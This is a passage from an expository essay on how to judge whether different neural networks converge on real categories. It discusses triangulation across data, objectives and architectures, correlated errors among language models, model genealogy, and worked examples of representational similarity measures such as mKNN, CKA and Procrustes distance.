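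The step about the undecided researcher is doubtful. An undecided researcher gives some probability to the hypothesis that the cloud scheme is irrelevant and both simulations are adequate, and some to the hypothesis that the first simulation's answer depended on its clouds. The simulations should agree if the first hypothesis is true and disagree if the second is. The researcher therefore has both a target and a rival, although someone who was certain either way would lack one of them. But this reply does not meet Harris's demand for a link to the world, because agreement equally supports the hypothesis that the cloud scheme is irrelevant and both simulations are wrong for some other reason.

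The dilemma is less of a threat to learners. A convolutional network and a transformer process photographs differently, but their designs are not competing descriptions of dogs, so both can be adequate. Changing the sensor or collecting new data also brings the case closer to the experiments for which Harris accepts the rule. But her point about the link to the world applies in full when only the architecture changes.

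### A table of variations for learners

The table applies the rule to the rival explanations listed earlier. In each row, the target hypothesis predicts that the new learner will group the same dogs together.

| Rival | Variation that tests it | What the rival predicts | What the variation leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Collect new photographs in which both brands of camera record both groups of dogs | The division disappears, or follows the camera instead of the dog | Faults common to both collections, and the objective |
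| Shared objective | Keep the data and architecture, but train the network to fill in missing parts of an image instead of naming its contents | The division weakens or takes another form | The data, and any pressure that both objectives exert |
| Shared architecture | Keep the data and objective, but replace the transformer with a convolutional or recurrent network | The division appears only with the original design | The data, the objective, and any preference for simplicity that all networks have |
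| Human selection of what is recorded | Let automatic devices record whatever passes, using a sensor that works outside the range of human senses | The division disappears once people no longer choose and frame the examples | People's choice of where to put the devices |
| Artefact of measurement | Apply a different similarity measure, and also score inputs paired at random | Measures conflict, or random pairs score about as high as true ones | Everything that happened during training |
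| Chance | Retrain from new random starting values, and test on dogs that played no part in the original finding | Each run produces a different division | Every systematic fault |

No row is enough by itself, and the last column shows where to look next. A variation is useless if it doesn't remove the suspected cause. For example, new photographs from the same website may come from the same two brands of camera.

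A learner may disagree because it cannot detect the category. Epidemiologists check for a similar problem with positive controls, which are well-established effects that any reliable method should find (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025, *Evidence triangulation in health research*). The researcher could similarly check whether the scan learner separates greyhounds from bulldogs. If it can't, its failure to find the new division is only weak evidence against it.

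Gutierrez and colleagues also describe negative controls, where the suspected bias is present but a real effect is implausible. Children of women who smoked during pregnancy are more often obese, but family circumstances might explain this. A father's smoking is associated with much the same circumstances but should have very little effect in the womb. If it also predicts obesity in the children, the circumstances are probably part of the explanation. The researcher could test the cameras this way by photographing several hundred identical bricks, half with each brand of camera, and training a learner on the pictures. If the learner separates the bricks into two groups, the cameras can create a division where none exists.

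### Changing one thing or several

In each row of the table, the researcher changes as little as possible. *Triangulation in biomedical research*, a commentary on the article by Gutierrez and colleagues, likewise recommends changing one causal assumption and holding the others constant, to see how much the result depends on that assumption. By contrast, someone who compares a photograph learner with a sound learner that has a different objective and different training data changes several features at once.

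Suppose that three rivals remain: a fault in the photographs, a preference built into the objective, and a peculiarity of cameras as sensors. Each has a probability of 0.1 if the division is not real, and each would have made all five learners agree. After the five agreements, the probability that the division is real is 0.56, and the probability of each rival is about 0.15.

If the researcher changes only the collection of photographs and the sixth learner agrees with the others, the probability that the division is real rises modestly, to 0.62, because the objective or the sensor could still be responsible for the agreement. If the sixth learner disagrees, the probability that the photographs were responsible for the earlier agreement is about 0.80.

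If the researcher changes the photographs, objective and sensor together, more can go wrong, so the probability that the new learner finds a real category might, for example, fall from 0.95 to 0.8. Agreement now counts against all three rivals and raises the probability of a real division to 0.84. After disagreement, however, the researcher has almost no idea what went wrong, because the probability is 0.24 for a real division and about 0.25 for each of the three rivals.

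If agreement seems likely, it therefore makes sense to make the combined change first, then change one feature at a time if the learners disagree. The sensor is hard to isolate because new recordings are also new data. Recording the same dogs at the same moment with both sensors comes closest to isolating it.

Changing one feature at a time can miss causes that work in combination. A crossed design avoids this by training a learner for every combination of the chosen features. Two collections of photographs and two objectives, for example, require four learners.

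| What produces the division | Old photographs, old objective | New photographs, old objective | Old photographs, new objective | New photographs, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real difference among dogs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The old photographs | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The old objective | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Either of these alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only the two together | Yes | No | No | No |

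Every row has a different pattern, so a researcher who trains all four learners can tell the five explanations apart. A researcher who changed only one feature at a time would skip the last column. They could not distinguish a real division from one that either the photographs or the objective was enough to produce, because whichever one they changed, the other would still produce the division. Training only the learners in the first and last columns would show whether the division survived, but would not distinguish between the four rivals.

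The danger in the last row is realistic. Cameras leave faint patterns of noise in their pictures. A network trained only to name breeds may ignore these patterns, but if the objective is to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, the noise becomes a useful clue, and the network may group dogs by camera. The problem requires both the photographs and the objective.

Crossing two versions each of the sensor, data, objective and architecture requires training 16 learners, whereas changing one feature at a time requires only five. Researchers often avoid this training by comparing existing networks, but these rarely cover all the combinations a planned design would include. Harris reports a similar complaint from Ryan O'Loughlin, who argued in 2021 that existing climate models differ in too many ways at once for a comparison to isolate any single rival. Agreement among such models,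 or among networks from different companies, can still count against several rivals together, but only if the researcher knows what the systems do *not* share. This is hard to know because companies often don't disclose their training data.

### Biases that run in opposite directions

Epidemiologists have thought about this problem at length because they often cannot run the ideal experiment. They cannot, for example, assign thousands of teenagers to drink or abstain for sixty years to find out whether alcohol causes dementia. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and, as far as anyone knows, largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and the researcher must name the main biases of each.

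Lawlor and colleagues' definition excludes the common practice of applying several statistical methods to one dataset. That practice has the same limitation as training three architectures on one photo collection.

They also advise researchers to work out, where possible, which way each bias pushes the result, and to include approaches whose biases push in opposite directions. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* cites a study of pesticides and non-Hodgkin lymphoma that compared patients with two control groups. One group came from the general population. Healthy people may be less likely than patients to remember their exposure to pesticides, which would make pesticides look more dangerous than they are. The other group had different cancers. If pesticides also cause some of those cancers,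 this comparison would make pesticides look safer than they are. If both comparisons gave similar results, it would be hard to attribute them to either bias.

Suppose the researcher suspects that backgrounds produced the division of dogs, because people photograph one group mostly indoors and the other mostly outdoors. Photographing all the dogs against a plain wall would remove this bias. A collection with the opposite bias would be a harder test. The researcher could photograph the dogs in pairs, one from each supposed group, with every pair in a different place. A learner that relied on backgrounds would then put the two dogs in each pair together, which would produce quite different groups.

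If backgrounds were responsible for the original division, a learner trained on the plain-wall photographs might still produce it by chance with probability 0.2. With the paired photographs, this might fall to 0.02. The backgrounds in the paired photographs would also make a real division harder to find, so say the learner would find it with probability 0.8, compared with 0.95 for the plain-wall photographs. Agreement on the plain-wall photographs would then raise the probability of a real division from 0.79 to about 0.95, and agreement on the paired photographs would raise it from 0.79 to about 0.99.

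This advice works only if the researcher is right about the direction of each bias, and it is easy to invent a direction after seeing the results. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* therefore treats triangulation mainly as something to plan in advance, by choosing complementary approaches, and not as a way to summarise existing studies. Before training any learners, the researcher can write down what the target and each rival predict.

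Comparisons across settings also assume that the real effect is the same in each. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that when results differ between populations, researchers must consider the biases and also whether the effect itself differs. If a second set of photographs comes from a country with different breeds, the division may be absent because those dogs lack it, even though it is real among the dogs in the first set.

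## Finding what the learners still have in common

The depth scanner was useful because the researcher already suspected the cameras. A shared cause that nobody suspects is more dangerous, since nobody will choose a variation to test it. The remedy is to audit the learners' history, starting with the training data and the people who chose and labelled them, then the objective, the architecture and any older network from which the learners are derived. The learners' mistakes give an early indication of whether they share such a cause.

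### The same wrong answers

Two learners that both give the right answer may agree because it is right, but this can't explain why they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. In that collection, coming from the same company raised the agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies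 and had different base architectures.

Some wrong options tempt anyone who half knows the subject, so two models can share more errors than random choice would predict without being especially alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly models in general are drawn to each question's wrong options, and counted only the agreement beyond that. They also measured how similar the models' writing was with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers compress better together than separately. Shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar, on a scale where 0 is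 chance and 1 is the maximum. How close the answers were in meaning made almost no difference. The relation between writing patterns and shared failure is modest, but it gives researchers a better way to pick dissimilar models than company names do.

Mistakes in the answer key could also create some of this agreement. Suppose that 2 per cent of four-option questions have the wrong key, and that the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that know 60 per cent of the answers will then agree in about 35 per cent of the cases where both are marked wrong. For models that know 95 per cent, the figure is about 87 per cent, because in most of those cases both gave the correct answer to a badly keyed question. The key could therefore explain part of the trend with accuracy that Kim and colleagues found. Wrong keys could also explain some of the shared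 failures in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), in which 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions. That is far more than the correlations between pairs would predict, and the excess remains with only one model per company.

Forecasting avoids the problem because later events show which answers were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation arises because every forecaster has a large error when an event happens that all of them reasonably thought improbable. But such events also raise the correlation among human forecasters, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference on their own, although the human figures come from other questions.

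Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. In the panels of AI judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and one with freely available weights. The experiment did not identify the cause.

The way a test is run can make errors look related. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable pattern in the questions a model got wrong together when it answered each one independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Researchers should therefore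 rotate the answer options and sample each answer independently before attributing related errors to the training data.

### Where the data come from and who chose them

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) argues that web text caused one set of shared errors. It put the same questions about 300 writing systems to four families of language model, such as whether a script represents sounds and in which direction people write it. The four families departed from the true frequencies in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. This is evidence against a quirk of one company's training as the cause, but it does not establish that the cause is web text, because current language models also have similar architectures and objectives.

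The broadest comparison for images is Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They recorded how 162 vision networks represented 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, then broke down each network's similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions. A dimension gives each photograph a weight, and the photographs with high weights might all show animals, or food, or things of one colour. A universality score measures how well a dimension reappears in the other networks, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The scores ranged from about 0 to 0.54. People could interpret nearly all the most universal dimensions, and most of these grouped objects by kind rather than by appearance.

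Scores differed more when the training data differed more. Among four networks that differed only in their data, one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Scores changed little when the datasets were more alike. Six networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scored about the same as six of matching design trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. Seven networks with the same architecture and objective but different web collections also had similar scores. Neither of these last two comparisons removes the suspected cause, because the two ImageNet collections come from one project and all seven web collections consist of pictures that people put online with text.

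Mahner and colleagues suggest that the universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. Networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Monkeys have no words for the objects, so the result for their neurons is evidence against a purely linguistic explanation. But people chose the photographs in both the training data and the test. Nine of the networks had also been trained further to match human judgements, which made eight of them more universal. We would expect that increase if human judgements track the world, but also if the networks share a human way of sorting it.

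In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of picture much more. They trained the same network from scratch on three sets of 10 million images: ordinary photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells. They then tested how well each version's representations of everyday scenes predicted activity in the brains of people looking at the same scenes. Training improved the predictions with all three kinds of image, but ordinary photographs helped the most. Some of the resemblance to brains therefore doesn't depend on people framing the pictures, and Raugel and colleagues attribute it to simple visual statistics that all three kinds share. The rest may depend on human framing, or just on the test scenes being everyday ones. It would be more informative about natural categories to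 compare the three versions with one another, rather than with brains, and see whether they group the same objects together.

The effect of the data is clearer in chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 networks that process molecules, materials or proteins. One network trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the networks of its general type that were trained on materials, including one with almost the same architecture. This shows how much the subject of the training data matters, but not what happens when two datasets cover the same subject with different faults.

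### Labels and objectives

Labels are the easiest shared cause to remove, because many training objectives don't use them. Mahner and colleagues compared nine networks trained on the same captioned photographs. Some used only the pictures, some learned to match pictures to captions, and some combined the two objectives. The networks trained only to match captions scored lowest on universality, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, so networks can evidently agree without captions.

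But human categories can still influence a network trained without labels. People assembled ImageNet by searching the web for pictures of named categories, so a network that trains on it without labels still sees pictures chosen to fit those categories. The "ordinary photographs" in the experiment by Raugel and colleagues also came partly from ImageNet. To rule out this influence, a researcher has to check how the pictures were found as well as whether the network sees their labels.

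Narrow objectives have a large effect. Mahner and colleagues looked at 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained for a different visual task, such as removing noise, estimating depth or naming objects. Average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across the groups of tasks and was highest for naming objects and scenes. The median over all 162 networks was 0.22, so using the same images and architecture was not enough to produce much agreement.

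Mahner and colleagues found no significant differences among broader objectives, and they conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. However, the estimated effects were large, and with only ten networks in one comparison and nine in another, even a substantial influence could fail to reach significance. A difference of zero would not rule out a shared cause either. If every objective rewards a network for telling photographed objects apart, all of the objectives could lead to the same groups, and switching from one to another would have no effect.

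Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether agreement measured on one set of images carries over to another. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one network match those in another. They calculated it for every pair among 64 vision networks on each of 23 image datasets, and checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756. Pairs of networks trained without labels were the most consistent, and pairs that combined a network trained on labels with one trained on captions were the least. The networks' architecture had little effect on consistency.

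All the learners in a comparison therefore also share the same test images. Medical images and photographs of aircraft produced rankings unlike those from almost any other dataset, so high agreement on everyday photographs may not extend to a specialised subject. The effect of the training objective is also hard to separate from that of the data, because only the networks trained on captions had used the largest collections, and none of those networks had trained on ImageNet.

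A shared objective can also make learners more alike during training. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained several world models with the same objective in five simulated environments, and gave each model images processed by a different fixed vision network. After early training, the world models usually agreed less than the vision networks did. With further training, the models that used transformers as their vision networks often became more alike again, so their agreement did not come only from the vision networks. The model that used a convolutional network remained different from the others.

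That could be an effect of architecture, but this predictor was also by far the worst at some tasks. It pushed a block into place in 26 per cent of trials, while the others succeeded in 68 to 90 per cent. The experiment also can't distinguish the effect of the objective from that of the environment, because all the predictors in a comparison shared both. Training another set in the same environments with a different objective would help to separate the two.

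### How much agreement needs no training

An untrained network has only its random starting values, so it cannot have learned anything about the world. Any agreement among untrained networks must come from their similar architectures and shared inputs. For example, texts of similar length or wording may end up close together in every network. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. The average share of nearest neighbours that two models had in common also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

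Usama and Chang conclude that the agreement left after training is a residue of shared architecture and data, but their figures do not establish this. The total score could fall even if training replaced agreement about length with agreement about meaning. Testing for this would require checking whether the *same* texts are neighbours before and after training.

Other studies had different results. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared two language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, before and after training. CKA fell from about 0.81 to about 0.01, but the overlap of nearest neighbours rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the fall in CKA to a few very large numbers in the trained representations. Related words, such as those on a common topic, were unusually close together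 in the trained models, but not in any of 20 tests on the untrained versions. Mahner and colleagues also found that untrained vision networks scored near the bottom of the universality scale.

Untrained networks provide a useful check on a claim about a particular category. If they also produce the category, agreement on it among trained networks is not evidence that they learned anything. If they don't, a high overall score before training matters much less. A network's width can also inflate CKA, which is another reason not to rely on the overall score.

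Cárdenas Piepereit also argues that architecture predicts CKA better than the organisation or the source of the training data does. Of the four models in the study, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process text from left to right, whereas the part of FLAN-T5 studied can use the words on both sides of each word. CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the first three and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. However, each model comes from a different organisation, so there is no same-organisation pair for comparison. FLAN-T5 is also the only model with a different architecture, and its training objective was different too. The overlap of nearest neighbours showed no clear division between the architectures, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 among the first three and from 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5.

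The evidence on architecture is better for vision. Mahner and colleagues compared 64 networks that had all learned to classify the same ImageNet photographs, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 transformers. Architecture explained an estimated 7 per cent of the variation in universality, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 29 per cent. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason some vision networks have more in common with the rest. Features that those architectures share could still be a reason they all agree.

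Agreement can also be high where learners fail. Usama and Chang sorted their problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. They suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention thinly over the whole text, which leaves less room for differences between them. The gap was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for common misconceptions and almost nothing for common sense. In mathematics it was reversed, with CKA 0.122 higher on the problems that more models solved. If each subject counts equally, the average gap is only 0.02. This is weak evidence that failure generally increases agreement, but it does show that agreement alone is a poor sign of success.

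### Descent from a common model

Developers often build a new network from a published one, or train it partly on another network's output. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, which is unsurprising because one is an extension of a model closely related to the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 would count as two learners if judged by company name, but they gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of such cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

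Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for longer. Research centres borrow parts of one another's models. Several European centres, for example, use the same ocean model, and Australia's main climate model has used an atmosphere model from the British Met Office. In *Climate Model Genealogy* (2011), David Masson and Reto Knutti measured how much climate models' simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall differed, then joined the most similar models into a family tree. Models from the same centre tended to fall on the same branch, as did models from different centres that shared an atmosphere model.

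Knutti and other colleagues later used such distances to give less weight to near-duplicates. Leaving aside how well each model matches observations, the weight of model i is:

weight of i = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ / σ)²])

The sum runs over every other model j. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and σ sets how close two models must be to count as relatives. An exact copy has a distance of 0 and adds 1 to the sum. Two copies therefore get a weight of one half each, while a model with no close relatives keeps a weight of nearly 1.

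To do the same for learners, a researcher would need to know, for some of them, which networks they were built from, which data they were trained on, and whether that data included other networks' output. The researcher could then use the learners known to be related to choose a reasonable value of σ. Climate centres publish much of this information about their models, but companies often withhold it for commercial networks.

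Similarity between learners is also harder to interpret, because two networks may be alike through descent or because both have found the same real category. The formula would reduce their weight in either case. If every learner correctly separated animals from vehicles, and the distances were based on that grouping, the researcher would treat them all as copies. The distances should therefore be based on features unrelated to the category, preferably arbitrary ones. Scholars tracing the descent of manuscripts rely on copying errors for the same reason, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd slip independently. The 99.87 per cent agreement between two commercial models is this kind of clue to descent.

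Edamadaka and colleagues built a similar tree for their scientific networks, using only the similarity of the networks' representations. The networks were grouped first by training dataset, then by how they treat rotated inputs, and then by architecture. A researcher can use such a tree to spot networks that are too alike to count separately, but not to tell whether they are alike because of a common ancestor or common data.

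### Data from human instruments

A more general objection is that even learners with separate data, objectives and ancestors depend on what people choose to measure. People design cameras, microphones and telescopes and decide where to point them. Satellite images show regions somebody wanted to see, at a resolution somebody chose. Medical scans reflect the conditions doctors look for. Combining these collections covers more of the world, but still only as people measure it.

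The objection also concerns scale, because learners trained mostly on roughly human-sized things might agree on categories that work only at that size. Physicists similarly find it useful to treat light as rays when designing a camera lens and as waves when studying a narrow slit, and moving between the two descriptions can require concepts that belong to neither.

Results from chemistry show that agreement is not confined to everyday objects. Some of the networks that Edamadaka and colleagues compared read a molecule as a string of letters, and others received its atoms' positions in space. The two types agreed more than image and text networks had in the best earlier comparisons. Among networks for materials, those that predicted energy more accurately were also closer to the best network. However, chemists devised the string notation, and for these small molecules the strings contain nearly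 the same information as the positions. Much of the other training data comes from simulations based on physical theory, so the networks may have agreed partly because they learned from the same theory.

Less encouragingly, the networks also agreed because of shared ignorance. Most of those that use atomic positions had trained on materials. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all of them produced representations that carried little information, and by measures of overall arrangement, these representations were more alike than those of familiar materials.

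Astronomy allows a test in which the instruments differ. According to *The Platonic Universe*, a galaxy's shape, motion and chemistry all depend on the same stars, gas and dust, however anyone observes it. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) applied 36 networks to Subaru telescope images of galaxies and to other instruments' observations of the same galaxies, which were either spectra or images, some of them infrared. In all 139 comparisons, at some stage of the networks' processing, galaxies had more of the same neighbours in both sets of observations than chance would produce. Most of this agreement remained after a correction for brightness, colour and redshift (the stretching of a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance). People cannot see infrared light, so the limits of human vision do not explain the result.

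The agreement did not extend to measuring the galaxies' properties. For each of 31 networks, Duraphe and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts redshift from the network's representations of one set of images. Within the same set, the formulas explained about half the variation in redshift on average. On the other set, every formula did worse than always guessing the average redshift. This is a strict test, because a constant shift in the representations, which a different brightness scale might cause, would ruin the formula's predictions while leaving every galaxy's neighbours unchanged. The networks may therefore encode the relevant physical information from both sets, but in different forms.

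These studies test particular versions of the objection, such as that agreement depends on visible light or on objects of everyday size. No study could test the broader version, that agreement depends on all data passing through human instruments, because any new data would pass through one too. The broader version also does not predict when agreement should fail or give a reason to expect a particular error. For example, people built both the camera and the depth scanner, but that does not explain why learners using their data would put the same dog in the same group.

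A selection problem remains. People tend to build instruments that detect what they already think is important, so a category could seem stable only because nobody has built an instrument that would miss it. A claim that a category is stable should therefore cover only learners that use the kinds of instrument people have built.

### What a researcher can remove today

| Shared cause | Can it be removed? | What this requires, or what prevents it |
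|---|---|---|
| Labels | Yes | Training without labels or captions, on images that nobody found by searching for category names |
| A common ancestor | Yes, in new networks | Training from random starting values on data that contain no other network's output |
| One collection's faults | Yes, for images and sound | New recordings from different devices and places |
| One objective or architecture | Yes | Training with several of each, preferably in every combination |
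| What all current networks share | Hardly | Nearly all learn through many small corrections to their adjustable numbers, and may favour the same simple solutions |
| Human choice of subject | Partly | Unattended devices can record whatever passes, but people decide where to put them |
| Human categories in text | No | Every writer already has categories |
| Human instruments | No | Different kinds of instrument can only rule out particular faults |

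For the most part, only someone who trains the networks can eliminate the removable causes. Someone comparing commercial language models can't take away a common ancestor or a shared collection of web pages.

The researcher can remove most of the causes in the table for the division of dogs by training new networks, without labels, on recordings from unattended sensors. Breeding is harder to deal with. People have bred dogs for particular shapes and tasks for centuries, so a division that every sensor detects may be a real difference between the animals that exists because of human categories.

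## Choosing what counts as the same representation

Even if the researcher trains the new networks without labels, on recordings from unattended sensors, someone still has to decide when two networks have found the *same* division of dogs. A similarity measure counts some differences between their representations and ignores others, so the choice of measure partly determines whether the networks agree.

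### Four measures and one small example

Learner A places a cat, a dog, a car and a bus at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. Learner B places them at 0, 5, 11 and 16. In A, the gap between the dog and the car is nine times the gap within each pair. In B it is only 1.2 times, so someone who saw the points without labels would hardly notice two groups.

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two learners have in common. For m items:

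mKNN = [1 / (m × k)] × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in learner A, and the vertical bars give the number of items in both sets. In both learners the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the bus. With k = 1, mKNN is therefore 4/4 = 1, a perfect score. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are or how the items beyond the first k are arranged.

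The second measure is the correlation of pairwise distances. Four items have six distances:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 5 |
| Car and bus | 1 | 5 |
| Dog and car | 9 | 6 |
| Cat and car | 10 | 11 |
| Dog and bus | 10 | 11 |
| Cat and bus | 11 | 16 |

Write a and b for a pair's distances in A and B, and ā and b̄ for their averages, which are 7 and 9. Then:

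r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²] = 82 / √(110 × 98) ≈ 0.79

Rotating, reflecting, shifting or magnifying all of a learner's points leaves this score unchanged. Adding a constant to every distance also leaves it unchanged, which is a drawback for anyone interested in categories. A learner whose distances were all 20 larger than A's would have a correlation of 1 with A, but its distance between dog and car would be only 1.4 times the distance within each pair.

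Neuroscientists call the comparison of such tables representational similarity analysis. It has several versions, which can give different scores. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than thirty measures and note that the original version compared only the rank order of the entries. The six distances are in the same order for A and B, ties included, so their rank correlation would be 1.

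Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products. The researcher first shifts each learner's points so that their average is zero. The inner product of two items is then the sum of the products of their coordinates, which is large and positive if both lie far from the centre in the same direction. If K_A and K_B are the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j) × K_B(i, j) / √[Σᵢⱼ K_A(i, j)² × Σᵢⱼ K_B(i, j)²]

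*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that this is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. After centring, A's positions are −5.5, −4.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and B's are −8, −3, 3 and 8. With one coordinate per item, the formula reduces to the squared correlation of the positions, which is 115² / (101 × 146), or about 0.90.

This is linear CKA, the usual version, which ignores rotation, reflection, shifts and overall scale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that it gives most weight to the directions in which the items vary most. Both learners spread their items mainly from animals on the left to vehicles on the right, which is enough for a high score.

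Procrustes distance compares the points themselves. The researcher rotates and reflects one learner's points until they lie as close as possible to the other's, and measures what separates them:

Procrustes distance = min over Q of √[Σᵢ |Q(aᵢ) − bᵢ|²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the positions of item i in the two learners, and Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. For the centred positions above, the remaining differences are 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the distance is √17, or about 4.1. This distance includes any difference in overall scale. If the researcher first scales both sets of points to the same total size, the distance is 0.33, on a range from 0 (a perfect match) to about 1.41.

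The scores 1, 0.90, 0.79 and 0.33 are on different scales, so they don't show that A and B are more alike by CKA than by the correlation of distances. A has a wide gap between animals and vehicles that is almost absent in B, and none of the four scores shows this.

### Ordering criteria by strength

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to relate such measures. It defines a criterion as a test of whether two learners agree on some relation among the items, to within a stated tolerance. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of learners that meets the first also meets the second. The table lists criteria that require exact agreement, from weakest to strongest, and applies them to the example.

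| What the learners must agree on | Do A and B agree? |
|---|---|
| The groups that form when each item is linked to its k nearest neighbours | Yes |
| Each item's set of k nearest neighbours | Yes |
| Each item's ranking of all the others by distance | Yes |
| The order of all the distances | Yes |
| The squared distances, apart from overall scale and an added constant | No |
| The squared distances, apart from overall scale | No |
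| All the distances | No |

Each row follows from the one below it. An item's k nearest neighbours are the first k entries in its ranking. The cat's ranking can be found from the order of all the distances by picking out those that involve the cat. Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change their order. But no row implies the one below it. A and B agree on everything up to the order of the distances and on nothing stronger. Shi and colleagues prove that two representations can be even less alike than A and B, with exactly the same order of distances but a CKA close to zero.

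This ordering shows that findings that seem to conflict may be compatible, since two learners can share the same neighbours but differ in their distances. Shi and colleagues think this explains much of the dispute over image and text networks, where the Platonic representation hypothesis implies agreement on all distances but the evidence for it came from neighbours.

Not all criteria fit into one chain. A minimum spanning tree, for example, is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Like the rankings, it follows from the order of all the distances, because one can build it by adding the shortest links first and skipping any that would join items already connected. But the rankings alone do not determine the tree.

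Shi and colleagues prove this with four points in a plane. In the first learner, the cat is at (0, 0), the dog at (0, 1), the bus at (2, 1) and the car at (2.1, 0). The second learner differs only in placing the car at (1.9, 0). Every item ranks the other three in the same order in both learners. The cat, for example, has the dog nearest, then the car, then the bus. Both trees link the cat to the dog and the car to the bus, then join the two pairs by the shortest link between them. In the first learner that link is dog to bus, at 2, because cat to car is 2.1. In the second it is cat to car, at 1.9. The rankings can't determine which link is shorter, because each ranking compares only distances from a single item, and these two links have no item in common.

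Two learners can also share a minimum spanning tree but differ in their nearest neighbours. Suppose one learner places cat, dog, car and bus at 0, 1, 3 and 6 on a line, and another places them at 0, 8, 10 and 13. Both trees run along the line from cat to bus, but the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat in the first learner and the car in the second. The order of all distances therefore determines both the neighbour sets and the spanning tree, but two learners can match on either one while differing on the other.

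Strictly speaking, the ordering holds only for exact agreement. Suppose the dog lies almost midway between the cat and the car in both learners, but slightly closer to the cat in one and to the car in the other. The learners will fail an exact test of nearest neighbours, even though their distances are nearly identical and would meet any reasonable tolerance. The tolerance is therefore part of the criterion, and two criteria with different tolerances may not be comparable.

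### Measures that let everything agree

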